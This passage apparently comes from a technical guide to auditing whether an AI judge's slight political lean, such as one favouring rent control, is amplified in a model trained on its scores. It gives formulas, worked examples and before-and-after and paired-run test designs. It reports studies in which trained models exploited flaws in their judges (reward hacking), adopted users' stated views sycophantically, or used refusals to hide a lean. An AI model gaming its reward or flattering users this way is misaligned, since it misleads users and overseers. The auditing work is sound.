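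The score gap of 0.20 assumes that the judge is split 55–45 on every pair. If the split varies between pairs, converting the average preference into a score gap can give the wrong sign. Suppose the judge prefers the supporting answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and rejects it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. Its average preference for support is 54%, but its average log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is −0.09. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly will score the *opposing* answers higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average log-odds, taken over pairs that set one stance against the other, determines the sign of the average score gap in such a model. An auditor who has the judge's probabilities should therefore convert each pair first and average afterwards.

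### The covariance theorem

Real answers differ in more than stance, and a theorem by Shapira and colleagues covers that case. Let g be 1 if an answer supports rent control and 0 otherwise. Then, for the optimal policy,

share after − share before = Cov(g, exp(score/β)) / Z.

The covariance is over answers from the *starting* policy, and Z is the average of exp(score/β) over the same answers. Support grows if supporting answers account for a larger share of the total exp(score/β) than of the answers themselves, and shrinks if they account for a smaller share.

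Shapira and colleagues wrote the theorem to explain sycophancy, so in their paper g marks agreement with a user's false belief. But the proof works for any bounded measurable trait, including a political stance or a graded rating of how strongly an answer expresses one.

For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes

share after − share before = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting share, m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) among answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average among answers without it. In the 55% example, setting the opposing score at zero gives m₁ = 7.4, m₀ = 1 and Z = 4.2. The shift is 0.25 × 6.4 / 4.2 = 0.38, which takes the adviser from 50% to 88% as before.

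The factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero, so training cannot increase a stance that the starting policy never produces, however highly the judge scores it. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so growth depends on whether the stance appears in the answers that the judge scores. A small run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step produces 76,800 answers, so the judge will probably never get to reward a stance that appears once in a million answers. The factor is also zero at p = 1, where every answer already takes the stance.

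When the lean is small compared with β, a simpler version is enough:

shift ≈ p(1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it) / β.

For the 51% judge at β = 0.1, this approximation predicts a rise of 10 percentage points, and the exact figure is 9.9. For the 55% judge, it predicts 50 points when the exact figure is 38, so the approximation is reliable only for small leans.

Comparing only average scores can also give the wrong direction for the shift. Suppose every opposing answer scores 0.1, while supporting answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 0.5 the tenth time. The opposing answers average 0.1 and the supporting answers 0.05. If the model starts evenly split, training with β = 1 lowers the share of supporting answers to 49%. With β = 0.1, the rare high-scoring answers get most of the weight, and the share rises to 85%. Because of this kind of reversal, which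 Shapira and colleagues warn about, an auditor should keep the full set of scores and not just the average gap.

The theorem also gives a practical forecast for each question, using the starting policy's own answers, sorted by stance and scored as in the audit:

forecast share = sum of exp(score/β) over supporting answers / sum of exp(score/β) over all answers.

The forecast requires no training. It can be unreliable when β is small, because a handful of top-scoring answers can then carry nearly all the weight. A standard check is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 300 answers have an effective sample size of 4, the forecast is nearly worthless.

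A small lean has its full effect at the optimum even when answers differ greatly in quality, as long as quality varies in the same way on both sides. The quality part of the score then multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same amount, so the odds still change by a factor of exp(lean/β). The policy learns to write better answers and also shifts its stance.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related rule for a single training step, which doesn't assume that training has reached its optimum:

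change in a trait's average level = Cov(w, trait),

where w is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In one test the researchers trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it did not. The sum of the step-by-step covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

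That close match is unsurprising, because the equation is an identity and has to hold if the sampling is good enough. The more useful finding is that the model got into the habit of following hints even though hints were not part of the reward. A stance can spread in the same way, through the qualities that accompany it. The rule also can't forecast changes, because calculating w requires the model from after the step. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

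### Best-of-N selection

A judge can amplify a stance without any training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for this:

share after − share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so β and the scale of the scores drop out.

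If answers differ only in stance and the judge scores support even slightly higher, the judge picks a supporting answer unless all N answers oppose. With N = 4, a model that supports and opposes equally often has a supporting answer picked 94% of the time. If the stance the judge favors appears in only 1% of the model's answers, it appears in 8% of the picked answers with N = 8 and 47% with N = 64.

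Here differences in quality do reduce the lean's effect. With N = 2 and answers that differ only in stance, support rises from 50% to 75%. If quality adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, a lean of 0.2 raises support only to 56%.

Best-of-N takes less compute than a training run, so it can also be used to check the predicted direction before training. For each of many factual questions, Shapira and colleagues had reward models score 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the predicted direction for agreement with users on factual questions,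 but it doesn't test the predicted size or opinions on contested issues.

### What GRPO's standardisation changes

The exponential formula assumes that the size of the score gap affects how far the policy shifts. In GRPO it may not, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference between a slight lean and a strong one. If eight answers differ only in stance, and four score 0.71 and four score 0.69, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the gap of 0.02 produces updates as large as a gap of 0.2 would.

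Uneven groups make a rare stance grow faster. If k of the eight answers support rent control, each of them gets √((8 − k)/k). One supporting answer among seven opposing ones gets +2.65, and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight answers take the same stance, the group has no spread and produces no update.

Vojnovic and Yun worked out where this process settles when a question has just two possible answers, a and b, and the judge gives a the higher score. For very large groups,

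final share of a = [1 + 2β²p + √(1 + 4β²p(1 − p))] / [2(1 + β²)],

where p is the starting share. The size of the score gap appears nowhere in the formula. For any p above zero, the final share is at least 1/(1 + β²), which is 99% at β = 0.1. If p is exactly zero, it stays at zero.

For groups of two, they also allow for a noisy judge that scores a above b only some of the time. Let γ be the probability that a wins minus the probability that b wins. Then

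final share of a = ½ [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4pβ/γ)].

A judge that always scores *a* higher has γ = 1, and one that does so 55% of the time has γ = 0.1. The table compares these cases with the exponential formula at β = 0.1.

| Training and judge | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential formula, 55% preference | 88% | 7% |
| GRPO, very large groups, a always scores higher | 99.8% | 99% |
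| GRPO, groups of two, a always scores higher | 95% | 90% |
| GRPO, groups of two, a scores higher 55% of the time | 71% | 10% |

Under GRPO, the consistency of the judge's lean can therefore matter more than its size. A tiny score gap that never changes sign pushes the policy almost all the way toward the opinion the judge favors, while noise in the scores limits the shift. Lee and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which average over the judge's possible scores. Averaging removes noise, which is normally an improvement, but it can also turn a slight, unreliable preference into a small gap that appears every time.

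Vojnovic and Yun describe dividing by the standard deviation of the scores as multiplying β by that standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.001. If differences in quality raise the standard deviation to 0.1, a gap of 0.02 between the stances equals 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 2 when nothing else varies. But the answers may become more alike in quality during training, which would increase the effect of the same lean.

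Dr GRPO leaves out the division, so the size of the gap matters again. For the exponential formula to apply, the developer must also change GRPO's penalty, because the usual version behaves differently from the KL term in the objective above.

### Which leans training finds first

A judge may have leans on dozens of topics, and they won't all show up at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether an auditor can predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. Their judges marked maths answers right or wrong, and each flaw was a type of worthless answer that some judges accepted. Their predictor, *exposure*, multiplies how often the starting policy produces such an answer by how often the judge accepts it.

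A flaw took hold in 12 of the 36 main GRPO runs, which used seven judges. The flaw with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, whereas the flaw that the judge accepted most often did so in only 6. In six more runs, the researchers planted two flaws at a time, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions about which flaw would take hold first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six. The time until a flaw took hold was also roughly inversely proportional to its exposure.

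Lyu and colleagues also tried a refined score, which was better at separating the flaws that took hold from those that didn't:

how often the policy produces the answer × (acceptance rate for that answer − acceptance rate for all answers) / standard deviation.

This is the covariance from the small-lean formula, divided by GRPO's standard deviation. It carries over to stances directly:

early push on a stance ≈ p(1 − p) × score gap / standard deviation of scores.

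Suppose the judge leans towards rent control by 0.2, and the adviser supports it half the time. The judge also leans towards abolishing all zoning by 1.0, but the adviser takes that position only 1% of the time. If scores on both topics have a standard deviation of 0.5, the early push is 0.10 for rent control and 0.02 for zoning, so the smaller lean shows up first. The order reverses at the optimum, where the exponential formula with β = 0.1 gives 88% for rent control and 99.6% for abolishing zoning. Lyu and colleagues saw similar late reversals, in which a flaw that the judge accepted more often displaced the one that had appeared first. An auditor who ranks topics by early push should therefore also calculate how often the adviser would take each position at the optimum.

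Their evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on maths. The worthless answers were so rare at first (19 in 174,760) that the researchers had to add examples to the fine-tuning data. The three control runs without such examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Opinions aren't held back by rarity in this way, because a policy that already supports rent control in 40% of its answers gives the judge something to reward from the first step.

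How soon a model picks up the judge's lean also seems to depend on whether the favoured feature tends to appear in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scored answers against a rubric, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or a fixed layout. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of tasks, with four features for each set. Because they planted the bias themselves, they could track the score with and without the bonus.

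The policy learned to earn the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps of each run to calculate an odds ratio between the feature and doing the task well, where 1 means no association. Within each type of task, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. On the health-care tasks, runs with ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 started at steps 68, 91 and 460. On the instruction-following tasks, runs with ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 started at steps 116, 301 and 478. Six runs are too few to establish a law, but the pattern is what one would expect from the covariance theorem. When a feature tends to accompany good work, the rest of the score rewards it too, so the policy produces it more often.

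For the adviser, this means a lean towards rent control will probably show up sooner if the policy already argues for rent control better than against it. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature in the two runs where the bonus had no effect. A bonus of 0.5 is also much bigger than most of the leans discussed here, so the step counts don't apply to them.

### Where real runs depart from the formula

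The exponential formula describes a policy that training has fully optimised. Shapira and colleagues say that deployed systems only approximate this, because reward models learn from limited data and training has limited compute. Most runs stop before the policy is fully optimised, so the actual shift may be much smaller than the forecast. In simple models of training, stopping early has a similar effect to a larger β. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty at all. In that case the formula puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, and how close the policy gets to that in practice depends on how long training runs.

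The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding answers that side with tenants on evictions may change what the adviser says about rent control, even if no training question mentions it. The forecast leaves out this effect, which is also an exception to the rule that an unvoiced stance can't grow, because training on related questions can introduce a stance that was absent from the answers to a given question.

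Differences in quality can also outweigh the lean. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 for supporting rent control, but the adviser's opposing answers score 0.3 more for being better written, which leaves a net gap of 0.1 in favour of opposition. At β = 0.1, support falls from 50% to 27%, so the policy moves away from the side the judge favours. Without the lean, support would have fallen to 5%. The lean therefore raised final support by 22 percentage points, but someone who looked only at the direction of the change would conclude that it had no effect.

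## Comparing the policy's stances before and after training

A forecast gives the shift that a judge's lean could produce. To find out what training actually did, an auditor compares the policy's answers to the same questions before and after training, then tests whether the judge caused the difference. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the starting policy and several checkpoints during training.
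2. Choose value questions, some on topics where the judge has a lean and some where it has none.
3. Sample several free-form answers to each question from each checkpoint, with the same prompt and settings throughout.
4. Classify the stance of every answer with a model unrelated to the judge.
5. Compute how much each stance changed, with a margin of error, and compare the result with the judge's lean.
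6. Repeat the training with altered scores to find out whether the judge caused the change.

Finding no change in step 5 doesn't rule out an echo, because the judge's lean can push the policy's stance one way while the rest of training pushes it the other. Step 6 is therefore still worth running, though it is expensive.

### Checkpoints and questions

Bhatia and colleagues traced models' stances through several kinds of training, saving checkpoints every 100 or 500 steps. Their protocol is a good base for most of the steps here. The most important checkpoint for detecting an echo is the last one before training on the judge's scores begins. An auditor who compared the finished adviser with the original pretrained model instead would attribute to the judge any changes in stance that came from supervised fine-tuning.

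The researchers built their questions from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for language models. They used GPT-4o to turn statements into questions and a clustering program to sort the results into 22 groups. They kept the 11 groups about topics on which people's values clearly differ, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They then used GPT-4o to remove questions that didn't involve values or had only one reasonable perspective, and drew 50 at random from each group, 550 in all.

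The city's adviser needs questions closer to its job, perhaps from residents' letters. They shouldn't appear in the training data, because the shift may be larger on questions the model was trained on. Some should also be worded so that a "yes" counts as opposing rent control, such as "Should landlords be free to set their own rents?" Bhatia and colleagues likewise classified stances towards the topic, so "Yes, we should stop all immigration" counts as opposing immigration.

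It also helps to avoid topics on which the starting policy almost always takes the same side. If 99% of its answers already support a position, even a judge that strongly favors it can raise that share by only one percentage point.

### Why multiple-choice surveys can mislead

Surveys with fixed options are easy to run and score, but the format can change the answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied a popular political questionnaire. Most earlier work had forced models to pick one of the questionnaire's options, but models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to pick. Their answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice and phrased the statements, and changed again when the questions were open-ended.

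A response bias, such as a tendency to answer "no", would mostly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if training left it unchanged. If training changes the bias, an auditor could mistake this for a change of opinion. Such biases can be large. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent models 20 moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms, to separate their stances from biases towards the word "yes" or "no", the option printed first, or affirmative verdicts in general. Every configuration had at least one of these biases. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum.

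Asking each question both ways separates the stance from the word. Let p₊ be how often the adviser supports rent control when "yes" means support, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" means support. Huang's measures are

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the word "yes" = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose both rates are 50% before training, and afterwards p₊ is 70% and p₋ is 30%. The stance is 0 both times, but the pull rises from 0 to 0.4. An auditor who asked only "Do you approve of rent control?" would report a 20-point rise in support, although the adviser had only learned to say yes more often.

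Even this check can miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost none on the flipped questions, but it favoured affirmative verdicts by 0.42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced everything else.

Free-form answers avoid most of this. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models record which course of action each one chose. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The dilemmas offered two clear courses of action, so agreement on open policy questions will probably be lower.

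*GYROval* (2026) reviews studies that found forced choice changes models' answers but differ on the direction, though one study found multiple-choice and open-ended answers fairly consistent. A survey can still serve as a quick first check, but the audit should measure the adviser's prose because that is what residents will read.

### Measuring the drift

With five answers to each question, Bhatia and colleagues collected 2,750 per checkpoint, at a moderate level of randomness (a temperature of 0.7) and with a limit of 256 tokens. GPT-4o's probabilities p for the three stances give the policy's stance distribution on a topic T:

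share of stance s = average of p(s | x, y, T) over questions x and answers y.

If five answers to one question have support probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, the support share for that question is their average, 0.5. The topic's support share is the average of the shares for its 50 questions.

Bhatia and colleagues call the change in a share between two checkpoints its *drift magnitude*. A second measure, *drift time*, shows how early the change happened:

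drift time = steps until the share comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value / total steps.

Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and support peaks at 0.62 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.69. If support first reaches 0.55 at step 300, the drift time is 0.3. The large rise in neutral answers that Bhatia and colleagues saw during fine-tuning on WildChat had a drift time of only 0.09.

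Drift time can help narrow down a cause. For example, if the adviser's support stops rising at step 50, before many of the judge's scores have accumulated, the policy may have been picking up a new format. But a flat, noisy line also has a highest point, and a wide margin of error makes its drift time short. Drift time therefore means little unless the drift is clearly larger than its margin of error.

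### Choosing the classifier

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92 of them, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Bhatia and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93.4% of the time.

Agreement between two language models is only limited evidence that their stance scores are accurate. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the stances in thousands of political answers. Their scores correlated at 0.92 with each other, but only at 0.74 with a human coder's on a subsample of 700. The two models may therefore share some mistakes.

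Classifier errors mostly shrink the measured drift if their rate is the same before and after training, but they can create apparent drift if they become more common after training. The people checking the classifier should therefore label answers from both checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer or how the classifier labeled it.

The training judge is a poor choice of classifier. Suppose it labels mildly pro-tenant answers as neutral and rewards neutrality. The adviser will learn to write mildly pro-tenant answers, the judge will label them as neutral, and the comparison will show no shift.

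Using the judge to grade the quality of the trained policy's answers has a similar problem. In one run in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge's acceptance rate for answers to 200 held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% during training, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Using a model related to the judge can be nearly as bad as using the judge itself. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) showed that judges favour models trained on the output of a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

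The leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates both judges give that student. It is the difference between the two, divided by the average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. Li and colleagues average this with the corresponding score for the other judge and its own student.

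For GPT-4o and Gemini the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the problem doesn't affect every pair. It also fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One derived from the other | 19.3–22.3% |
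| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from supervised fine-tuning on a model's own text. When the large models only labelled preference pairs for DPO, which is closer to RLAIF, the score was 5.2%. The score was generally higher on subjective questions than on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

Li and colleagues measured preferences about quality, so their finding may apply less strongly to a classifier that only has to name a stance. But the precaution takes little effort. If the adviser's judge is a GPT model, the auditor can use classifiers from two other developers and report the results for each separately.

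### Adding the judge's lean

Measuring the policy's stance before and after training can show that it moved. To tell whether it moved in the direction the judge rewards, an auditor also needs the judge's preference rate from the matched-pair audit. To compare that rate with the policy's answers, the auditor leaves out the neutral answers and calculates the percentage of the rest that support rent control.

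Since the judge's 55% is a preference and not a target, it still pushes an adviser that starts at 70% upwards, away from 55%.

| Support before | Judge prefers support | Support after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 53% | Moved towards the judge's side without overshooting |
| 50% | 55% | 76% | Moved towards the judge's side and overshot: amplification |
| 70% | 55% | 76% | Moved towards the judge's side, but was already more one-sided than the judge |
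| 70% | 55% | 60% | Moved against the judge's lean, although it is now closer to 55% |

An auditor who looked only at the distance from 55% would get the last two rows backwards. The policy's final share and the judge's preference are both estimates, so the gap between them needs a margin of error that covers both. The cause is uncertain in every row, because other parts of training could have moved the adviser in either direction.

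### A worked example

Suppose the auditor asks the adviser 50 questions about rent control and collects five answers to each question from each checkpoint, before and after training. The auditor finds that support rises from 40% to 62% and opposition falls from 40% to 20%.

Five answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so 250 answers contain less information than answers to 250 different questions would. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling questions:

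1. For each question, subtract the support share before training from the share after.
2. Draw 50 questions at random from the list, allowing repeats.
3. Average their changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

In this example, support rises on 27 questions, stays the same on 12 and falls on 11. The changes have a standard deviation of 41 points, so the standard error is 41/√50 = 5.8 points and the interval runs from about 11 to 33 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give an interval from 13 to 31, which is too narrow. Huang took the same approach with 1.35 million trials, resampling the dilemmas, and each comparison had at most 18 dilemmas.

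The adviser's stance has clearly shifted. Of its answers that take a side, 76% now support rent control, so it appears to have overshot the judge's 55%.

With 50 questions, however, an auditor can reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more (an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level). Detecting a 5-point shift would take around 530 questions if the changes vary this much. An auditor who finds "no significant drift" on 50 questions could easily have missed a 10-point shift toward the judge's opinions.

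Adding questions reduces the margin of error more than adding answers per question. Suppose about half the variance in this example comes from randomness between answers to the same question. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the margin of error would be about 9 points for 20 answers to each of 50 questions, and about 6 points for five answers to each of 200 questions.

Testing many topics raises the risk of a false positive. If nothing has changed and the auditor tests 11 independent topics at the 5% level, there is a 43% chance that at least one will look significant. A standard correction for multiple tests, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg method, reduces that risk.

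### Refusals, hedging and changes of style

The classifier prompt that Bhatia and colleagues used puts an answer that avoids taking a stance in the neutral category. That works for tracking what users read, but it can hide a lean or create a false one. Suppose the adviser avoids taking a side in 60% of its answers before training and 20% afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 24% | 48% |
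| Oppose | 16% | 32% |
| Avoids taking a side | 60% | 20% |
| Support among answers that take a side | 60% | 60% |

Support and opposition have both doubled, so the judge may have rewarded direct answers rather than a particular opinion. The auditor should report the last row alongside the ordinary drift, and count refusals separately from balanced answers that reach a middle position.

Timoneda studied 7,500 conversations with six AI systems and found that refusals hid Grok's lean on abortion. Grok refused to take a position in 85% of its answers on the subject. With each refusal scored as 5 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), it looked moderate whoever was asking. When it did take a position, its answers averaged about 4 for strongly liberal users and almost 0 for strongly conservative ones.

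Timoneda also tested whether the results would survive if every refusal had hidden the answer least favorable to them. Applied to the adviser, this test shows that its support could have either risen or fallen with training. Counting hidden views, its support share could have been anywhere from 24% to 84% before training and from 48% to 68% after it.

Pressing for an answer can narrow the range. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) used a simulated user who either pushed an assistant for its opinion over five turns or argued with it without asking for one. Models that began with a disclaimer sometimes took a side by the end. But arguing also led many of them to adopt the user's view. The median rate of this sycophancy across 13 assistants was 50% when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued. A simulated user meant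 to reveal an echo of the judge's opinions should therefore press for a direct answer without taking a side. Another option is to prevent the policy from refusing, then classify what it writes instead.

Changes in answer length can also distort the comparison. Suppose training makes the adviser's answers longer, so that the recommendation now comes in the last paragraph. A 256-token limit may cut the answer off before the recommendation, in which case the classifier will label it neutral. The limit has to be long enough for the checkpoint with the longest answers.

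A change of tone is harder to deal with. If the adviser used to write "rent control may help some tenants" and now writes "rent control helps tenants", the classifier's probability of support might rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Such changes could add up to a large drift even if the adviser never changed sides. Comparing each answer's most likely label, as well as the probabilities, shows how much of the drift comes from answers that switched categories.

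The auditor can also have an unrelated model rewrite the answers from both checkpoints in the same tone and length, then classify them again. When Li and colleagues used rewriting to study leakage, removing stylistic features cut the leakage score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. If the adviser's stances still differ between checkpoints after rewriting, tone is unlikely to explain the drift, though someone should check that the rewriting model hasn't changed the stances.

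### Working out the reward from two checkpoints

With access to the policy's probabilities, an auditor can also estimate what training rewarded without classifying any answers. This means reversing the exponential formula:

implied score = β × log(probability after / probability before) + constant.

The constant cancels when the auditor compares two answers to the same question. Christian and colleagues use this *log-ratio* as an implicit reward. Their β multiplies the reward in the exponential formula, so it is the reciprocal of the β used here.

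This test can reuse the matched pairs from the judge's audit. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a supporting answer from −210 to −205, and that of its opposing partner from −212 to −209. The log-ratios are 5 and 3. At β = 0.1, the implied lean is 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2 points, the same as the judge's measured lean. One pair is weak evidence because any quirk of wording affects the result, but the average over several hundred pairs can be informative. An implied lean smaller than the judge's suggests that training stopped well before the optimum, and a much larger one suggests that something else contributed, such as GRPO's standardisation.

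Christian and colleagues also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for the words that a change had favoured most. The plain log-ratio works badly for this. If a word's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. A word that goes from 20% to 40% gets only 0.69. Their *mixture-weighted* version multiplies the log-ratio by the word's average probability in the two models:

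½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability before and q the probability after. The common word now scores 0.21 and the rare one practically zero.

To validate this, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "duty". They compared eight measures by how many of the ten words each ranked in its top ten, using nine questions kept out of training. When the prompt format matched the one used in training, four measures, including the mixture-weighted one, found all ten words. Without the matching format, the mixture-weighted measure tied for best with one that weights by q alone. The researchers preferred the mixture because, with it, swapping the two models only reverses the ranking.

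The model was altered heavily, with 50 passes over 360 examples, and the answers were single words. A slight lean spread across whole paragraphs would be much harder to find. The weighting also doesn't suit long answers, because any particular paragraph has a tiny probability in both models. The plain log-ratio on matched pairs works better for long answers.

The log-ratio can't identify the cause either, because it gives an implied reward for almost any two models. Christian and colleagues used it to compare Llama with Gemma, though neither model was derived from the other.

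### Testing the cause with paired runs

The clearest way to isolate the judge's effect is to train two copies of the same starting policy on the same prompts, under judges that lean in opposite directions. Suppose support for rent control rises by 25 points under a judge that favours tenants and by 15 under one that favours landlords. Then

shared drift = (25 + 15)/2 = 20 points

judge's effect = (25 − 15)/2 = 5 points.

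Anyone who compared only the stances before and after training would have attributed all 25 points to the tenants' judge. The landlords' judge would have seemed to have no influence, because support rose despite its lean, but it held support down by 5 points.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used this design to test whether a judge's favourite animal could affect a small model that the judge trained with GRPO. They needed the pairing because the spread of the shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the judges' effect.

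A single pair of runs can't show that the judges caused a difference, because even two runs under the same judge sample different answers and can end with different stances. Kim and Choi repeated most experiments with 8 to 28 pairs, each with its own random seed, and applied a sign-flip test. If the judges make no difference, each pair's result is as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Suppose six pairs give judge effects of 7, 3, 6, 4, 8 and 2 points. Only 2 of the 64 combinations give an average that far from zero, so the p-value is 0.03. With five pairs, the p-value can't get below 0.06, even if every effect has the same sign.

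Halving the difference assumes that the two judges lean equally strongly and that their effects add to the shared drift. The second assumption fails near 0% and 100%. Suppose other parts of training would take support from 50% to 90%, and one judge multiplies the odds of support by 7.4 while the other divides them by 7.4. Support ends at 98.5% with the first judge and 55% with the second. Averaging the two results gives a shared drift of 27 points, when it is really 40. Doing the calculation with log-odds, ln(support/opposition), gives the right answer.

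In a real audit, the auditor has to create the opposing judge. Adding a sentence to the judge's prompt is easy, but it may change more than the lean. The auditor can also classify each answer's stance during training and subtract twice the measured lean from the scores of supporting answers. With a lean of 0.2, a supporting answer's score falls from 7.2 to 6.8, while an opposing answer's score stays at 7.0. This adjusts only for the average lean, so a judge whose lean varies a lot between questions needs a separate adjustment for each kind of question.

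With preference pairs, the auditor can swap the labels instead. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, trained one model on a biased judge's labels, one on the same labels reversed, and a control on a neutral judge's labels. The control is needed to measure how far each of the other two moved, because the two shifts need not be equal. Their models wrote lists of numbers, so reversing the labels did no obvious harm. Reversing every label on the adviser's answers would also reward bad writing, so the auditor should reverse only the labels of pairs that differ in stance and are otherwise equally good.

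Kim and Choi went a step further and removed the judges' disagreement from the reward. Both judges scored every answer, and the policy trained on

reward = c + α × s,

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them. Setting α = 1 gives the first judge's score and α = −1 gives the second's. At α = 0 only the part that both judges share remains. In the two experiments where they tried this, the judges' effect disappeared at α = 0, while the policy moved as far from its starting point as before. That is strong evidence that the difference between the judges' scores caused the effect.

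An auditor who can't do extra training runs can compare topics instead. If the policy is echoing the judge, its stances should shift more on topics where the judge leans more strongly, and always in the direction the judge leans. This is weaker evidence, because the judge may lean most on topics where the policy already argues one side better, but it requires no further training.

### Random and hand-set scores

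Removing the lean keeps the other information in the judge's scores, while replacing them with random scores removes all of it. Training on random scores can still change a policy substantially. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's maths test score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

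*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards, combined with the clipping rule that limits each update, mainly change how varied the policy's answers are. That change alone could make the policy look as if it had picked up a judge's opinions. If 60% of the policy's answers support rent control and training concentrates its probabilities as much as squaring and rescaling them would, support rises to 69%. A judge that favoured tenants could produce the same shift, even though the rewards here were random.

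The random-score run must start from the same checkpoint as the real one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the results differed. A control run on an earlier version of the adviser could therefore give the wrong baseline. Identical scores can't replace random ones, because GRPO makes no update from the reward when every answer gets the same score.

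The auditor can test whether the audit works by planting a known lean in the scores. For example, the auditor might add 0.2 points to every answer that supports rent control, on top of random scores or those of a judge without a lean, and check that the procedure detects the resulting shift. Repeating the test with bonuses of different sizes would show the smallest lean that the audit can detect with the available questions and training steps. If a planted lean of 0.2 points produces no measurable shift, then finding no shift under a real judge with the same lean is little evidence about whether a longer run would produce one.

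## What controlled training runs found

Controlled training runs can show how much a model's opinions shift, but few have used a real AI judge on contested questions. Some researchers trained with an AI judge but measured only the quality or accuracy of the answers. Others measured opinions but supplied the feedback themselves, using labels they had planted or survey answers they had mixed.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

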